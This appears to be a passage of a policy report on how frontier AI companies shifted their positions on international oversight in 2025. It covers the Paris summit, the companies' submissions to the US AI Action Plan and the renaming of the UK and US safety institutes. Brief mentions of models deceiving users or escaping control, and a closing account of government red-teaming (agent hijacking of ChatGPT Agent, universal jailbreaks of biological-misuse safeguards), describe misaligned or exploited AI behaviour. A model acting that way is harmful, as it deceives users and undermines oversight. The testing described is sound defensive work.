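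Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the leaders' declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Most of it was about access to AI, jobs, energy and the needs of poorer countries. On safety, it praised the earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments without adding to them. The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment made in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement, to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent international scientific panel. A forum and a panel are the third of the five steps, so the declaration supported more international oversight than OpenAI's blueprint did, but it would not have bound any developer.

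The US declined to explain its refusal to sign the summit declaration, according to Law Gazette. Alliance News' *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentioned reports that American officials had objected to the wording, which included the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". The British government, by contrast, agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security.

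Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, questioned the British explanation, saying it was difficult to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the US, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated the government's reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords more than five months later. The emphasis on security also fits the new name that the UK gave its AI testing institute three days after the summit.

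### Amodei's "missed opportunity"

Amodei's complaint about the summit became the best-known company reaction. In his full statement, which Anthropic published, he listed three subjects for the top of the next summit's agenda. The first was that democracies must lead in AI and keep authoritarian countries from using it to gain global military dominance. He thought that control of the supply chain, including chips and the machines that make them, deserved much more attention. Readers can easily miss this emphasis if they take his complaint as a plea for global governance.

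Amodei's second subject was security risks. He mentioned people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. He cited a report that nearly 100 experts had published before the summit, and Anthropic's own evidence that models can deceive their users if developers do not train them very carefully. His third subject was economic disruption, and he wanted governments to start measuring AI's effects on work. He expected AI to be like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030.

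In his statement, Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had promised in Seoul, and to make dangerous capabilities easier to measure, with help from outside evaluators. Each government would do this "for developers building in their countries". He wanted "international conversations" to deal with risk more fully, but he did not ask for an international body. His position was close to what Anthropic had wanted since 2023, and it was a stronger demand than OpenAI's voluntary scheme because a company could not opt out. Amodei's disappointment with the summit was partly about safety and partly about geopolitics, and on geopolitics he was closer to Vance than the phrase "missed opportunity" suggests.

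### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI (2025) said in a statement on 7 February that it looked forward to discussing how AI could drive economic growth. It also reported on its voluntary commitments and promised to keep them. It had published safety reports for five new models since Seoul, and the US and UK safety institutes had tested two of its models, o1-preview and o1. A day later, Altman addressed European regulators in *Le Monde*. According to Asia Business Daily, he called AI central to an "existential challenge" for the EU's future and urged the regulators to consider the consequences of their decisions. He wrote that Europe had to "allow innovators to innovate" for growth and jobs. In 2023, he had used the language of existential danger about AI itself.

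At the summit, Altman said that Vance had "said a lot of things that I really liked" (Fox News, 2025). His example was Vance's point about the scale of the economic opportunity, so the remark does not prove that he agreed with the rest of the speech. He told Axios that the event had a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). He said people were excited and thought that "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe".

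Lehane was more explicit about the contest with China. At a briefing beside the summit, he said that only the US and "the CCP-led China" could build AI at scale and that one of them would build its "global rails", according to *OpenAI pivots to provider of ‘democratic AI’ in face of ‘autocratic AI’* (Hersey, 2025). He praised Vance's account of productivity leading to prosperity and freedom. OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for US government agencies in January and hoped to offer government services to other countries, probably starting with close partners such as NATO members. If the choice is between American and Chinese rails, a government that buys from OpenAI is also siding with the US, an argument that OpenAI could use to sell its services. That framing also leaves little room for an international body that includes both countries.

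Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke on 10 February, the day before Vance. "The biggest risk could be missing out," he said (Pichai, 2025, *The AI Action Summit*). The problems he named were inaccurate answers, deepfakes, effects on work, energy use and unequal access. He did not mention extinction risk, which Hassabis, who was in the audience, had signed a warning about in 2023. Pichai wanted governments to rely on existing laws and fill the gaps, and he wanted policy to be "aligned across countries" because AI could not flourish if each place had different rules. Aligned rules are international and would also save Google money, but they don't require a supervising body. Hassabis continued to support global institutions that year, so Pichai's speech does not represent all opinion inside the company.

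Microsoft was the clearest exception to the companies' turn away from international institutions in early 2025, although the evidence comes from Natasha Crampton, who led its delegation, and not from its chief executive. She wrote the week after the summit, in *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, that Microsoft continued to support the UN as it set up the scientific panel. She wanted close links between the experts' safety report, the international network of safety institutes and the companies' own safety work. She also backed a voluntary reporting framework from the G7, a group of large democracies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had joined the framework too. By supporting a UN panel, Microsoft had moved from the first of the five steps to the third, days after the US refused to sign a declaration that endorsed the same panel.

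### Critics from both directions

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the experts' safety report, thought the summit had not taken major risks seriously enough. Many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley were extremely disappointed, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. The US and UK both declined to sign, and the institute's reason was much closer to the UK's than to the US's.

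Others welcomed the shift away from safety. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of European-style regulation. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green took a third position in *Expert Comment*. They welcomed the move away from the earlier summits' narrow focus on safety but thought that Paris had missed a chance for global AI governance. A person could want more international oversight and less talk of catastrophe, so the summit's change of subject was not in itself a rejection of oversight.

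### Who led the change of tone?

The dates give some support to the view that the companies led the shift. Altman's article on a US-led coalition and Amodei's essay on an entente both appeared before Trump won the election. OpenAI released its blueprint before he took office, and Amodei had called for stronger chip controls before DeepSeek's success made the subject urgent. In Paris, Pichai talked about missing out a day before Vance talked about opportunity. The blueprint is weaker evidence, however, because OpenAI published it more than two months after the election, when it could guess what the next administration would want.

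There is also evidence that governments led this shift. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings leaders were more interested in getting data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. OpenAI had an interest in saying so because it wanted to build those data centres, but Macron's public remarks are consistent with its account. Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth* is also consistent with it. Lehane's submission to the White House in March began by quoting Trump's order and Vance's Paris speech. That month he told Axios (2025) that OpenAI's work was "intersecting with where the administration is going", and described a global "vibe shift" in which the biggest risk might be missing out on the opportunity.

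How far the companies were following governments seems to differ by subject. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the case about competition with China before the new administration took office, so they cannot simply have copied it. Governments did more to demote safety. France broadened the agenda, Vance dismissed the old one in his speech, and OpenAI and Google spoke in terms that suited both hosts and visitors. Companies still had some freedom to differ. Anthropic's Amodei publicly criticised the summit and Microsoft's Crampton supported a UN panel, and neither company had to give up the American market to do so.

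## What did the companies ask of the US AI Action Plan?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan in March 2025, and none asked for an international agency. All three wanted the US government to promote American AI abroad, work with allies and, to differing degrees, keep advanced chips from China. They agreed less about domestic rules. OpenAI and Google wanted a national law to override state rules on frontier models, while Anthropic did not mention state law and asked for a much stronger government testing programme.

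Anthropic sent its reply on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google sent theirs on 13 March. Microsoft made its main request in public on 27 February, before releasing a full submission. According to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025), Meta did not publicise its proposals, but NITRD released them in April with everyone else's. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) examines 45 of the responses closely and uses a language model to sort the full set by outlook. It found that advocacy for safety was largely absent from the industry's replies, with Anthropic a notable exception. None of the 45 was from xAI.

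### Access in return for relief from state law

Lehane, writing for OpenAI, proposed that companies give the federal government access and share what they had learned in exchange for federal protection from the 781 AI-related bills he had counted in state legislatures. Officials would learn about the risks of the newest systems and about capabilities that served the national interest. They could test models at federal agencies' secure sites, check foreign models for back doors and coordinate technical standards for guarding against national security risks.

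Lehane's list of what companies would receive in return was longer: classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, protection for any information they shared and fewer obstacles to their national security work. Companies that took part would also get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He called participation "purely voluntary and optional", but limiting this protection to participants would give companies a strong incentive to join.

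Lehane did not specify what a company would have to disclose, or what officials could do if they tested a model and found it dangerous. He endorsed the principle that developers should be free to work as they see fit if they follow common-sense standards and are "held accountable when they don't". But the scheme contained no penalty, not even the loss of legal protection for a company that ignored a warning.

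OpenAI was also asking for new protection from state regulation in return for commitments the government had recently had without granting it. Meyer pointed out that most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already promised this kind of testing voluntarily under Biden. Until Trump revoked Biden's order in January, two months before OpenAI's proposal, developers of the most powerful models had also been legally required to report their safety tests. OpenAI was now offering to do part of what had been compulsory voluntarily.

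Lehane's figure of 781 overstates the problem his proposal would address, because it counts every AI-related bill so far that year, while the preemption he described would apply to rules on frontier model security. His only example was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier.

In 2023 Altman told the Senate that he wanted licences for systems approaching AGI. In OpenAI's submission, Lehane wrote that the American AI sector now "approaches artificial general intelligence", but he did not ask for licences. OpenAI wanted less regulation even though, by its own account, the condition for stricter regulation was closer to being met. This is better evidence that OpenAI retreated from national licensing than from global oversight, because the international authority proposed in 2023 was meant for systems well beyond AGI.

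Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also prioritized preemption, but did not offer access in return. Google argued that frontier models should be regulated by federal law and that a patchwork of state rules would slow development. It could accept some federal regulation of particular uses of AI, such as in healthcare, where existing rules had gaps. It did not want developers to be held responsible when customers misused their models. Meta also objected to state rules, which it said would raise costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Carvão and colleagues counted Meta among the supporters of preemption. The companies pursued preemption well beyond this consultation.

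### Government testing

Lehane suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" to the federal government. The institute, part of the Commerce Department, had signed agreements with AI companies to test their models. Under OpenAI's plan, the department would work with the White House's AI adviser to oversee an office that connected companies with experts across the national security and economic agencies. Companies would no longer have to deal with many agencies separately, and the office could still run tests. But because the programme would depend on companies choosing to take part, officials would have less freedom to press them.

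Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the institute, which officials renamed that June, and to build on its agreements with companies. It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the institute, to work with the intelligence agencies and the departments of defence and homeland security to develop tests for national security risks. The testing would require classified computing facilities and a team with expertise in both AI and national security.

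Anthropic also supported requiring developers to test for critical national security risks, but only if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. It said the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh such evidence. Amodei had gone further in 2023, when he asked for a regime in which new models would have to pass safety tests before release. In 2025, Anthropic did not explain what should happen to a model that failed.

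Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released in February, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to help with parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the US and UK institutes had supported this finding. Anthropic did not think that DeepSeek's R1 had dangerous capabilities of this kind, but in Anthropic's early tests R1 had answered most questions about biological weapons even when the questioner's malicious intent was clear. Anyone can download R1, so American officials could test it without DeepSeek's permission, but they would need the staff and equipment that Anthropic was asking for.

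Anthropic also asked for less on transparency than Amodei had after the Paris summit three weeks earlier. He had wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans. In its submission, Anthropic urged the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to share information about how they test and secure their models, and to move them towards a common standard of disclosure. Anthropic may have judged that this was the most it could get from the new administration.

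Google wanted NIST to lead on voluntary tests for major risks, security guidelines and help for private testing firms. It thought the government should be able to evaluate frontier models in areas where the government had special expertise, such as nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. It also complained that AI policymakers had given "disproportionate attention to the risks" and had often ignored how misguided regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness, though it added that this was beginning to change under the new administration. Seventeen months earlier Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had said that the world should treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.

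Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* measured the change of mood by counting uses of the word "safety". It reported one use each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions, none in Meta's, and only references to the AI Safety Institute in Anthropic's. That count is too low for OpenAI, whose submission from Lehane used the word at least three times, once in the institute's name and twice in a request that Washington represent American companies in standards bodies and encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. Counting the word is also a crude method because it misses Anthropic's long discussion of biological weapons, which the company presented as a national security issue. Platformer suggested that this framing was a way to make safety concerns more palatable.

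### Chips and the three tiers

The companies disagreed most about the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to stop China from obtaining advanced American chips through other countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Meyer reported that fewer than 20 were in the top tier and could import chips without a cap. Most of the rest were in the second tier, where the rule limited how much computing power companies could build, and China was in the third.

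Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers but change who belonged in each:

- Tier I would take in American allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed a low risk of passing chips on. The caps on computing power would go.
- Tier II would hold only countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier III. They would face stricter security conditions and have a clear route to promotion.
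- Tier III, meaning China and a small group of countries aligned with it, would have no access to "democratic AI systems".

He described the aim in sales terms. The total market was the whole world except China and its few allies, the market within reach was the countries that preferred to build on "democratic rails", and the US should win as many of those as possible. Governments in the top tier would take on obligations about how they used AI on their own citizens and how well they guarded American technology. They would not have to check whether a frontier model was safe, and the US would take on no obligations itself.

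Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. It asked the administration to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China and that existing controls did not cover. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but excelled at generating text, which developers increasingly needed for the later stages of training. The Diffusion Rule let buyers in second-tier countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic thought smugglers could exploit this and asked for a lower threshold and more money for the bureau that enforces the controls.

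Microsoft's Brad Smith wanted to abolish the caps. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), he wrote that Vance "got it right" in Paris and that the Biden rule would become a gift to China's AI sector. Microsoft's customers in second-tier countries such as Poland, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing capacity. Smith expected them to turn to Chinese suppliers, as many countries had done for 5G mobile networks. Microsoft had a direct interest, since it planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the US and the rest abroad, and Smith had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland.

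But Smith also wanted to keep the rule's requirement that advanced chips go only to certified, secure data centres, whose operators had to prevent smuggling and stop adversaries from using their services. He asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to enforce this requirement. Microsoft runs such data centres, so it was accepting binding duties supervised by one government. The company objected to limits on the quantity of chips, but it did not treat outside checks on data centres as unworkable in principle.

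Google supported the rule's security goals but thought it placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Meta mainly worried that the government would restrict the export of models that anyone can download. According to Platformer, Meta argued that such controls would stop the US from competing and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds. Platformer noted that Meta did not mention researchers who had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military.

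These positions match the companies' business interests fairly closely. Microsoft and Google sell cloud computing around the world, and Meta gives its models away. Anthropic mostly sells access to its models, so limits on data centres abroad would cost it less. This is a reason to be careful with the companies' claims about what national security requires, though it doesn't make any of them wrong about the rule.

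### The nearest things to an international institution

The closest OpenAI came to proposing an international institution was a "Compact for AI" among the US, its allies and partner countries. Lehane proposed it in his chapter on infrastructure. Members would ease access to capital and supply chains for AI projects and agree on some common standards to protect data centres and the technology in them. Over time the compact could grow into a global network that would compete with China's infrastructure alliances.

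The compact reaches only the first of the five steps of oversight, which is shared standards, and those standards would protect American technology from theft and diversion. Lehane gave the compact no staff, no right to examine a developer and no role in judging whether a model was safe to release. It was also an alliance against a particular country, unlike the authority that Altman and his co-founders had proposed in 2023.

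Anthropic proposed binding agreements between governments on chips. Any country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before it could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It would have to align its export controls with those of the US, take security measures against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The Diffusion Rule already allowed for such agreements. Anthropic also wanted AI companies to work with the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to monitor what adversaries could do. These proposals involved considerable international cooperation, but none would have let a foreign government inspect Anthropic.

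Google's proposal came closer to oversight of AI models themselves. Google wanted the US to work with "aligned countries" on standards for the most advanced systems, including common thresholds for risk, and to follow existing standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It also proposed a norm of "home government" testing, which it described as "test once, run everywhere". A company whose model had capabilities relevant to national security would work with its own government on narrow, rigorous tests, and other countries would accept the result.

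The advantages of home-government testing are that the US government has classified weapons knowledge that most other countries lack, and that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in every market. But other countries would have to trust the US government to judge American companies it had an interest in promoting, and Google wanted the American tests to be voluntary. The idea also works less well between countries that are not allies, because a norm that applied to everyone would require the US to accept the Chinese government's assessment of DeepSeek.

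In the same submission, Google asked Washington to combat "restrictive foreign AI barriers". It wanted American officials to discourage other governments from slowing AI development through regulation, write strong digital trade rules into future trade agreements, and promote frameworks that reflected American values at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Lehane made a similar request about copyright, asking the US to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their legal regimes on American AI companies.

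The clearest support for cooperation between governments on safety came from the companies' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *FMF Response* (2025), dated 14 March, urged the US to strengthen coordination with foreign testing agencies such as the UK AISI, the second of the five steps. It argued that working with these agencies was essential to deploying American systems abroad securely and would build international trust. The forum also supported voluntary testing by government experts before and after release. Its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so all of the companies covered here except xAI backed a request that was more cooperative than most of their own. However, a joint statement carries less risk for each member than an individual one, and OpenAI did not ask for cooperation with foreign institutes in its own submission.

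### The requests compared

In the table, "none reported" means that neither Carvão and colleagues nor PYMNTS mentioned such a request in their accounts of the company's submission.

| Company or group | International agency | Inspection | Shared standards | Mandatory testing | Preemption | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No; voluntary access for the US government | Yes, with allies, for the security of data centres and technology | No | Yes, for companies in the voluntary scheme | Keep three tiers, widen the top one, end caps |
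| Anthropic | No | No | Yes, on disclosure and security, led by the US | Yes, if evidence of critical risk appears | Not mentioned | Tighten |
| Google | No | No; opposed checkpoints on model development | Yes, through ISO and with aligned countries | No; voluntary tests by the home government | Yes | Reduce the burden on cloud companies |
| Microsoft | None reported | None reported; accepted US certification of data centres | Yes, built on NIST's risk framework | None reported | None reported | End caps, keep security rules |
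| Meta | None reported | None reported | American standards, spread through open models | None reported | Yes | None on open models |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | No | Yes, plus cooperation among testing institutes | No; voluntary tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The first two columns are almost empty, but the companies agreed on little else. Only Anthropic supported a legal duty to test, and it was the only individual company that wanted stricter limits on chips across the board.

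### The China argument

OpenAI's case against state AI laws relied on competition with China. Lehane wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage", by which he meant the advantage that its developers gain when rules restrain only their American rivals. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The US leads China in AI, but its lead is narrow and shrinking.
2. State laws bind American developers and are harder to enforce against Chinese ones.
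3. Complying with them costs American developers money and may reduce the data they can train on, so the US loses some of its lead.
4. If China overtook the US, authoritarian AI would prevail over democratic AI.
5. Congress should therefore override the state laws.

The second step is plausible. A state can pursue a company with offices in San Francisco far more easily than one in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, and fining a company would not retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The third step is much weaker. Lehane wrote only that state laws "could" impose burdensome requirements that "may" hinder competitiveness, and he gave no estimate of the cost. For a developer with a $100 million training budget, the scale SB 1047 targeted, writing a safety plan and hiring an auditor would be a small expense, although legal liability or a delayed release might not be.

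He combined this argument with a separate complaint about the inconvenience of many inconsistent state laws. That complaint would be just as valid if China had no AI industry, and a single strict federal law would resolve it. The China argument would still apply to a federal law, which would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If the argument is sound, it is a reason against almost any demanding rule that one country adopts by itself, including the compulsory tests that Anthropic was prepared to accept.

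Lehane used the same reasoning on copyright. He argued that Chinese developers would train on whatever they liked, so if American companies could not do the same under fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called it absurd that the US would immediately lose if its companies had to pay for licences. It also pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were citing DeepSeek in support of policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was widely known. Kwon had invoked American competitiveness against SB 1047 five months before R1 came out. This is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek changed OpenAI's mind about state laws, but it doesn't show that the competitiveness argument is wrong.

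The argument depends on rules that restrain only one side, so it does not count against an agreement that gives the US and China equal duties. Such an agreement would remove the second step. Ho and colleagues started from the same problem in 2023 and concluded that rivals should accept rules too. Someone who believes Lehane's first three steps and also believes that advanced AI could be very dangerous has a reason to want the kind of authority that OpenAI once proposed.

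Equal duties might still burden the two countries unequally. If an agreement capped yearly growth in capability at the frontier, the leader would have to wait while the follower caught up. Inspection alone would not slow either country down, but the one with better technology would have more secrets for an inspector to steal, and both Lehane and Anthropic were worried about model theft. An American official could reasonably ask negotiators to account for these differences. The China argument, as Lehane presented it, does not address them.

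A more serious reply is that China would not keep such an agreement, or that nobody could tell whether it had. Lehane did not discuss a treaty, but his description of China supports this view. He wrote that the Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that it regarded violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". If the US kept an agreement while China secretly broke it, the US would be worse off than under state laws, because it would not know it was falling behind.

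Verification would be hard, as Ho and colleagues thought in 2023. R1 made it look harder by suggesting that a developer could build a strong model with less computing power than inspectors might be watching for. A data centre also looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or running a harmless one. The US and its allies can apply export controls without China's consent, which is a great advantage over a treaty.

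Yet the companies' own claims suggest that some verification is possible. Anthropic predicted that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. A country would struggle to hide that much power use, even if it spread the work over several sites. In January Amodei had made a similar point when he argued that China could not smuggle in millions of chips. Lehane wanted the government and industry to develop security features built into chips, to stop diversion in second-tier countries. If governments can track chips well enough to enforce export controls, they have part of what they would need to check an agreement. However, China would have to admit inspectors, and it might make its own chips without such features.

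How much the reply matters also depends on what the agreement requires. A country that secretly broke a cap on capability could gain a large advantage, so a cap would need very good verification. A promise to report serious accidents or share testing methods would need much less, because a country would gain little by breaking it. The objection is therefore strong against the fifth step of oversight but weak against the first three. It could also have been raised in 2023, when OpenAI proposed its authority without explaining what to do about a state that refused to join.

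### How much the silence proves

The companies knew that the administration's goal was dominance, so their not mentioning a global agency is weaker evidence than it seems that they had stopped supporting one. The National Science Foundation had also asked only for the "highest priority policy actions". A company that still believed in an eventual global agency for superintelligence could sensibly leave it out of a reply about what one government should do first.

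The companies also had practical reasons not to annoy the people reading their replies. OpenAI asked for faster security clearances and funding for models built for classified work, Anthropic wanted federal agencies to use AI wherever staff process text or images, and Google wanted faster approval for its cloud services.

This excuse has limits. The government had invited suggestions on international collaboration. OpenAI used all fifteen pages allowed, but Google used twelve and Anthropic ten, so neither of them left out a global agency for lack of room. Other respondents raised ideas that the administration was unlikely to welcome. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions of 721 organisations. It found 605 on gathering evidence of risks, some of which called for compulsory testing or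 outside audits. According to IFP, frontier developers tended to avoid that subject and concentrate on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation. However, campaign groups that were not seeking government contracts had less to lose by making unwelcome proposals.

What the companies wrote is better evidence of their positions than what they left out. They didn't have to mention foreign regulation, but Lehane asked Washington to represent American companies' interests in safety standards bodies, and Google wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. The authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 and the audits that Hassabis thought might come one day would both have been such checkpoints.

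## How did the companies respond when the UK and US safety institutes were renamed?

The frontier AI companies kept working with the British and American testing institutes after both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive promised continued cooperation on the day the British institute was renamed. OpenAI and Anthropic later published detailed accounts of tests with both institutes, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the American one in May 2026. That year, the White House did more harm to the American institute than the renaming had, by ousting a director and restricting what the institute could publish.

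### What the institutes did before 2025

The UK launched its institute in 2023, and the US set one up inside NIST after Biden's AI order of October 2023. Neither could regulate companies, so both depended on developers to give them access to models. The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement provided for access to major new models before and after public release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks, and ways to reduce those risks. It also planned to work closely with the UK to suggest safety improvements.

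Testing a model before release can reveal problems while the developer can still fix them easily. But the agreements let the company decide whether to release the model.

In November 2024 the UK and US institutes joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), along with bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China was not a member. In their mission statement, the members called themselves technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. The network is the clearest example of the second of the five steps of oversight, which is cooperation among national testing institutes.

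Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among dozens of companies, universities and campaign groups that had asked Congress in 2024 to make the US institute permanent. Fifty groups wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 July (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). In October the technology trade association ITI and the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged the leaders of both parties to pass a law before that Congress ended, arguing that it would help American competitiveness and national security (ITI and ARI, 2024). ARI noted that committees in both chambers had already advanced suitable bills.

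Congress did not pass the bills, so the institute had no law of its own defining its job. A commerce secretary could rename it and give it new tasks by announcement.

### The UK chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would have a new team working with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and closer links with the national security agencies.

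The institute's remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with these subjects through other programmes. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

Kyle's letter still covered risks that might come from AI models themselves and not only from people who misuse them, though the word "security" might seem to exclude the former. He cited a warning about these risks in the report chaired by Yoshua Bengio and wrote that the government must not ignore it. The government repeated the point in a written statement to Parliament the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025) and promised to share the institute's research with allies.

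Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was disappointed and thought the government appeared to be pivoting from safety towards national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Both descriptions are partly true. People worried about discriminatory software had lost a possible ally, but the institute kept the tests that required access to unreleased frontier models.

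In the same press release, the government announced that its new Sovereign AI unit had reached an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. It was not a testing agreement. Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Claude could help British agencies, and that Anthropic would keep working closely with the institute "to research and evaluate AI capabilities in order to ensure secure deployment".

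In these remarks Amodei used the institute's new name and did not object to the change, although three days earlier he had complained that the Paris summit neglected serious risks. He had little reason to object if the testing continued. His comment also appeared in a government-written announcement of a commercial opportunity the government was offering, so it is weak evidence of what he thought of the change.

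### The US chooses "standards and innovation"

In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the American institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body, and that officials had left it out of the Paris summit. The name then under consideration still included "safety", and under an early draft of the announcement the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities, including international work.

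Five days later, on 3 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quoted him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was strange because the renamed institute had never had the power to regulate anyone. The new centre's testing would also focus mainly on national security.

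CAISI stayed within NIST and became the industry's main point of contact with the federal government for testing. Its tasks fell into four groups:

- make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess adversaries' AI systems, including for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour, and compare them with American ones;
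- develop security guidelines, help industry write voluntary standards and coordinate testing with other federal agencies;
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

The word "demonstrable" gives CAISI less reason to study dangers that researchers expect but have not yet observed. Kyle had explicitly kept the risk of an AI system escaping human control in the UK institute's remit, whereas Lutnick's statement did not mention it. Lutnick's three examples were not a complete list, however, so CAISI could still study that risk.

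The last task was a bigger change. The US still belonged to a network meant to help governments understand advanced AI, but its representative was now supposed to oppose regulation that some other members might adopt. One member, the EU, had already passed the AI Act.

Much of the new remit resembled what companies had requested in March, including OpenAI's request for a single "front door" and Google's for help against foreign rules. The companies did not necessarily write the policy, since Vance had already taken the same position on foreign rules in Paris.

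Supporters of the institute seem to have been relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped to organise the letters to Congress, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In 2026, when OpenAI was asking for federal testing to become compulsory, its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* described CAISI favourably as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump".

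### Joint testing in 2025

The companies' most informative response came on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of testing with both institutes. The posts show that the renamed institutes were still doing demanding technical work.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and log into websites for its user. CAISI had early access and then tested the released version. It found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, a method of taking over an AI agent by feeding it malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other sites.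 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

From May, the UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. OpenAI gave it prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The institute tested a safeguard, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tested it again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

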